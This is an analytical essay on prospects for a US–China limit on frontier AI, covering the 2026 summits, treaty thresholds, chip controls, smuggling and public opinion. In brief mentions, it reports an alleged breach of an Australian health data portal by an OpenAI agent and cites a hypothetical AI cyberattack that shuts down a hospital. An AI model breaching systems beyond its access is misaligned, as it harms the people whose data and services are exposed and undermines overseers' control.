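Governments' beliefs about the danger are harder to measure, but their actions give some indication. The United States banned most CFC aerosols without waiting for other countries because the ban was worthwhile by itself. No government has capped its own developers' training in the same way, which suggests that none thinks a cap would be worthwhile by itself. They may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where they would accept a limit if their rivals did too, or they may see a limit as a bad deal even if everyone complied, as American senators saw Kyoto.

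A successful trial of verification would help distinguish these possibilities. If inspectors could reliably catch cheating, David Sacks's objection that the United States can't check on China would lose most of its force. An American government that still refused a limit binding China equally would probably be in the Kyoto position, and better monitoring would not change its mind.

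## Whether enough countries would join

Most proposals for a limit on AI would fail if either the United States or China stayed out. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. How many other countries must join depends on how long the limit has to last. Estimates by Scher and colleagues imply that a pause by the United States alone would bring a delay of about six months, while a joint pause with China would bring a couple of years. A one-year slowdown could therefore work with two members, but a ban lasting decades would need nearly every country that could assemble a few thousand chips.

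Governments are reluctant to join a treaty before their rivals do, so environmental treaties take effect only once enough countries have ratified them. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries, including industrialised ones with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36 per cent of those emissions, so once it refused to ratify, the others couldn't reach 55 per cent without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

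An AI treaty could use computing power in the same way. China has 15 per cent of the total, so a treaty with a 90 per cent threshold could not take effect without both China and the United States. Neither would have to stop before the other did. But either could block the treaty for everyone, or demand large concessions for joining, as Russia did.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they set up boards for trade and investment. AI became a bigger subject in September, when Xi visited Washington less than two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown.

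By then the American government had said it opposed slowing AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that shortly before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

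At the White House, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but he didn't ask for a limit on its development. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The American account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) match on both points, although the Americans call the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI.

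On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened controls on Chinese access to chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

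The presidents then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and again said AI must remain under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI in a speech the same day, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a limit on training or on the speed of development.

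The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but it still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and assign technical staff to the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gives the example of an AI system that accidentally shuts down a hospital in a cyberattack.

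A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

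### Would China refuse to pause?

Bessent's claim that China won't pause is a prediction, because neither government has publicly offered the other a limit that would bind both. The 2026 record contains much clearer evidence of an American refusal than of a Chinese one. That doesn't show China would agree, since its officials talk about both controlling AI and catching up, often in the same speech.

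Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The organization would coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI, but Li did not propose that it restrict how powerful AI could become. In September 2026 China published a new safety framework that supports sharing information about risks and cooperating on tests, according to the researcher Bharath Reddy in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* (The Indian Express).

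Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security, published an essay the same month about the danger of AI in the hands of "hostile forces". His examples included American models that can find weaknesses in computer systems and threaten China's infrastructure. A government with this fear might want a treaty that restrains American companies, but it might equally try to build the same capabilities as fast as possible.

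Chinese officials and state media reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay, which said a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. The essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on renting chips abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The state-run Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook" (Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also kept China from the computing power it needed.

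Beijing has a point, because Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead. But whether a limit would freeze that lead depends on its design. If both countries agreed to stop at the level of today's best American model, Chinese developers could catch up but not overtake. If the limit on new training were instead set well below the level both had already reached, each country would keep its existing models, and most of the gap would remain.

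A freeze on chips would be hardest for China to accept, because it would fix the American advantage at about five to one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly fixed a ratio for battleships, allowing Japan three tons for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. China would probably insist on a larger share than it has now, or on permission to keep building until the gap was smaller.

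The American lead over China is small. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This is close to the six months that Scher and colleagues suggest. The United States could slow down alone for a while if it led by several years, and neither side would lose its position in a freeze if there were no lead. With a lead of about half a year, the United States has an advantage to protect, and China can reasonably hope to overtake it.

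### The lesson of China and climate

One reply to Bessent is that American senators said much the same about China and carbon when they rejected Kyoto's approach in 1997. Yet in 2014 Xi and President Obama announced climate targets together, and China promised that its emissions would peak around 2030. China became the world's largest maker of solar panels and electric cars. According to analysis published by the website Carbon Brief, by late 2025 China's carbon dioxide emissions had been flat or falling for about 18 months.

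The senators were nevertheless right for a long time. China's emissions roughly tripled between 1997 and 2013, and it later changed course in large part out of self-interest. Coal smoke was polluting its cities, it wanted to import less oil, and its manufacturers could sell clean technology abroad. It also chose its own targets and faced no penalty under the Paris Agreement for choosing modest ones. A limit on AI would offer China no comparable export industry and much less freedom to set its own terms.

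China's record on ozone is more relevant, since the Montreal Protocol did impose binding limits. China did not sign in 1987 but joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, and India followed in 1992. Both had refused to join without money and technology, and both later phased out CFCs. So China's refusal of one offer is weak evidence that it would refuse a better one. But the fund could compensate factory owners for the cost of switching chemicals, whereas nobody knows what payment would persuade a government to give up a chance of leading the world in AI.

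### Leakage, from steel to AI models

Suppose a carbon price leads a European steelmaker to cut its emissions by 100,000 tonnes, and a competitor in a country without a carbon price expands to fill the orders, emitting an extra 20,000 tonnes. Global emissions then fall by only 80,000 tonnes, and the leakage rate is 20 per cent. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) compared 25 studies and found typical estimates of 5 to 25 per cent, with an average of 14. The EU now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and some other goods, so that moving production abroad no longer avoids the cost.

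A cap on AI training could leak in similar ways. Companies might train their models in a country outside the agreement, and researchers might move there. If members bought fewer chips, outsiders could buy more of them at a lower price. Chinese companies have already worked around a different kind of restriction by going abroad. They could not buy Nvidia's best chips, so they rented them in Southeast Asian data centres, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

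If 14 per cent of a cut in carbon emissions leaks to countries outside the agreement, 86 per cent of the benefit remains. For AI, it matters more where the leaked computing power ends up. It may do little harm if it is scattered among hundreds of small companies, but a developer that gathers it all for a single training run could build the system that the members agreed not to build.

The knowledge inside a finished model spreads even more easily, because many developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download and train further. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. This is hard to reconcile with its figure of seven months for Chinese models, because most of the leading open models are Chinese. The two estimates cover different periods and models, and neither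 is precise. By either estimate, a country outside the agreement could start from a model less than a year behind the frontier without paying for its training.

China's membership would therefore reduce leakage more than its 15 per cent share of computing power suggests if the agreement also stopped members from publishing stronger models, because outsiders would lose their main source of free ones. China may be moving towards such a restriction for its own reasons, since Reddy writes that officials have discussed with the industry whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced models. Bessent, however, told Congress that he wanted more open models so that a few large companies could not dominate, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

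Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully stop leakage either. In September 2026, three American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of collecting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models to train their own. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use this method.

### Could chip controls do what Montreal's trade ban did?

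Because the United States and its allies control most of the chip supply, they could refuse to sell to countries that stayed out, much as the Montreal Protocol's parties refused to trade CFCs with non-parties. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would inspect and certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and a country without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

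American export controls also apply trade pressure, but for a different purpose. A country could escape the Montreal trade ban by joining the Protocol or by showing that it met the limits. China cannot escape the American controls by limiting its AI, because they are meant to keep China behind. The controls therefore give China no reason to accept a cap. They also strongly encourage it to develop its own chips, which would eventually make the threat of withholding American chips worthless.

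For Belfield's agreement to attract China, the United States would have to sell it chips that it now withholds. Many American politicians would object that the Chinese military can use them. Washington still allows limited sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but selling a few chips for money is easier than promising a rival a steady supply as its reward for joining a treaty.

The present system has grown to cover data centres anywhere in the world. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that, under the rule of 16 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Suppliers must also find out who ultimately owns their customers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips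 Abroad* (2026) puts the amount of computing power at about 750 H100 chips.

At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's ban begins, in about 15 days. They would need nearly eleven months to match the training of GPT-4. The rule would therefore hinder a Chinese company trying to train a frontier model abroad, but it would not enforce a strict cap even if everyone obeyed it. The limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones, so a company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of several unlinked data centres.

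The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report every month. The government may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, much like a climate club's tariff. But a climate club would drop its tariff once a country adopted the carbon price, while Malaysia can avoid these penalties only by helping to keep chips from China.

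### What smuggling shows

Many chips get past the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's computing power. One company under scrutiny is Singapore-based Megaspeed, which bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years for data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed denies sending chips to China.

A trade ban can succeed despite some smuggling. The phase-out of CFCs succeeded even though, in the mid-1990s, officials ranked them second only to cocaine among the contraband passing through Miami. Smuggled CFCs did damage only in proportion to their quantity, and demand fell as people replaced old air conditioners. Demand for AI chips, however, would keep growing under a cap, and smuggled chips would be worth more the longer the cap lasted.

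The American controls have still had some effect, since China has a fifth of the United States' computing power. But its developers are only months behind, partly because they can learn from others' models. Chip controls alone would probably delay a determined country outside the treaty but not stop it. They would work better if China joined and its own customs officers looked for smugglers.

China can also retaliate, which few countries outside the Montreal Protocol could do. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons, then suspended some of these restrictions as part of a trade truce. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

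### Offering chips to those who join

Access to chips is a stronger incentive for countries that have few of them. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The companies did not have to accept a limit on training, but the deal shows that some governments and companies will accept outside conditions to get chips.

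The Biden administration had tried to make this into a general system. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers, with unrestricted access for close allies, quotas for most others and almost nothing for China and other rivals. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally cancelled it in November 2026. A country's tier depended mainly on its relationship with Washington, so even this system would not have rewarded a country for limiting its own AI development.

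A treaty could replace that test with one that any country could pass. Indonesia, for example, might be allowed to buy as many chips as it could afford if it registered its data centres and admitted inspectors. It would lose nothing by accepting a ban on frontier training, because it has no frontier developer. The United States and China would give up the most by joining, and they would also be the least tempted by the offer of chips.

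### What other countries could do

Several smaller countries control parts of the supply chain that neither superpower can quickly replace. The Netherlands decides where ASML may send its most advanced machines, and has never licensed their export to China. South Korean companies make much of the fast memory in AI chips, and Japan supplies many of the materials. If these governments acted together with Taiwan, they could demand monitoring as a condition of supply, even if the United States objected. But they would risk losing American military protection, which would be a serious loss for countries near China, Russia or North Korea.

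Countries that host data centres could contribute information. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. A treaty would need such records for a register of chips. Other countries could offer a neutral place for inspectors to work, or lend their own inspectors, whom each rival might accept more readily than the other's.

Other countries have their own reasons to want a limit. VOA reports that Australia alleged that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Australia is not part of the new incident channel, although an accident with an American or Chinese model could happen there as easily as in the United States or China.

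Some countries might prefer to build AI together. A joint European or Asian laboratory would make its members less dependent on American companies and give them a technology to bargain with. It would also add a competitor to the race, unless its members promised to stop when the others did. The countries outside the United States and China together have at most 10 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so they would find it hard to reach the frontier anyway.

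Another option is to sign a treaty without the superpowers and hope that they follow. Canada and other countries did this with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty made the weapons disreputable and their use declined for years. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia and felt threatened by it, decided to leave. An AI treaty without the superpowers would leave nearly all frontier development unrestricted, so its members would be setting an example while giving up little themselves.

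### What the public thinks

The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16 per cent were more excited, and 42 per cent felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, at around half, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 per cent.

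Pew did not survey China, but the market research company Ipsos did in 2024. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 per cent of Ipsos's respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 80 per cent in Indonesia, 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole.

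Neither survey included a question about an international limit. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one, came closer when it polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. About 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development with little regulation. These answers are weak evidence of what people would give up for a limit, or of whether they would still want one if China refused to join.

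The American government's position is less popular than its confidence suggests, and a later administration could gain votes by changing it. Trump himself warned in August about a growing backlash against data centres, though many opponents of the centres may care more about their electricity bills than about superintelligence. The Chinese government faces less public pressure to slow down and doesn't have to win elections, so it could accept a limit without public support, but it would need its own reason.

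Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI. A median of 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. A council of the two superpowers, like the one in the MIRI draft, would give control of the world's AI rules to two governments that people in other countries trust less than the EU.

### Events to watch

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. If they merely confirm the dialogue, little will have changed. A promise to warn each other before very large training runs would matter more, because it would be their first agreement to cover AI development as well as accidents. Such a promise is also one of the early steps in MIRI's plan.

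| Event | Participation becomes more likely if | Participation becomes less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| The first serious use of the incident channel | The other government answers quickly and shares technical details | Nobody answers, or one side uses the information for propaganda |
| The end of the trade truce on 10 January 2027 | The two governments extend it and keep AI talks separate from trade | New limits on chips and rare earths end the talks |
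| The next change to American chip controls | Washington offers chips in return for inspections | It tightens the controls whatever China does |
| China's decision on open models | It restricts the release of its strongest models | It publishes them to weaken American companies |
| Progress in Chinese chip-making | China still needs foreign chips and machines | It can supply itself, so outsiders lose their leverage |
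| A law limiting frontier training in either country | It takes full effect once the rival adopts the same limit | Legislators reject it because the rival has no such law |
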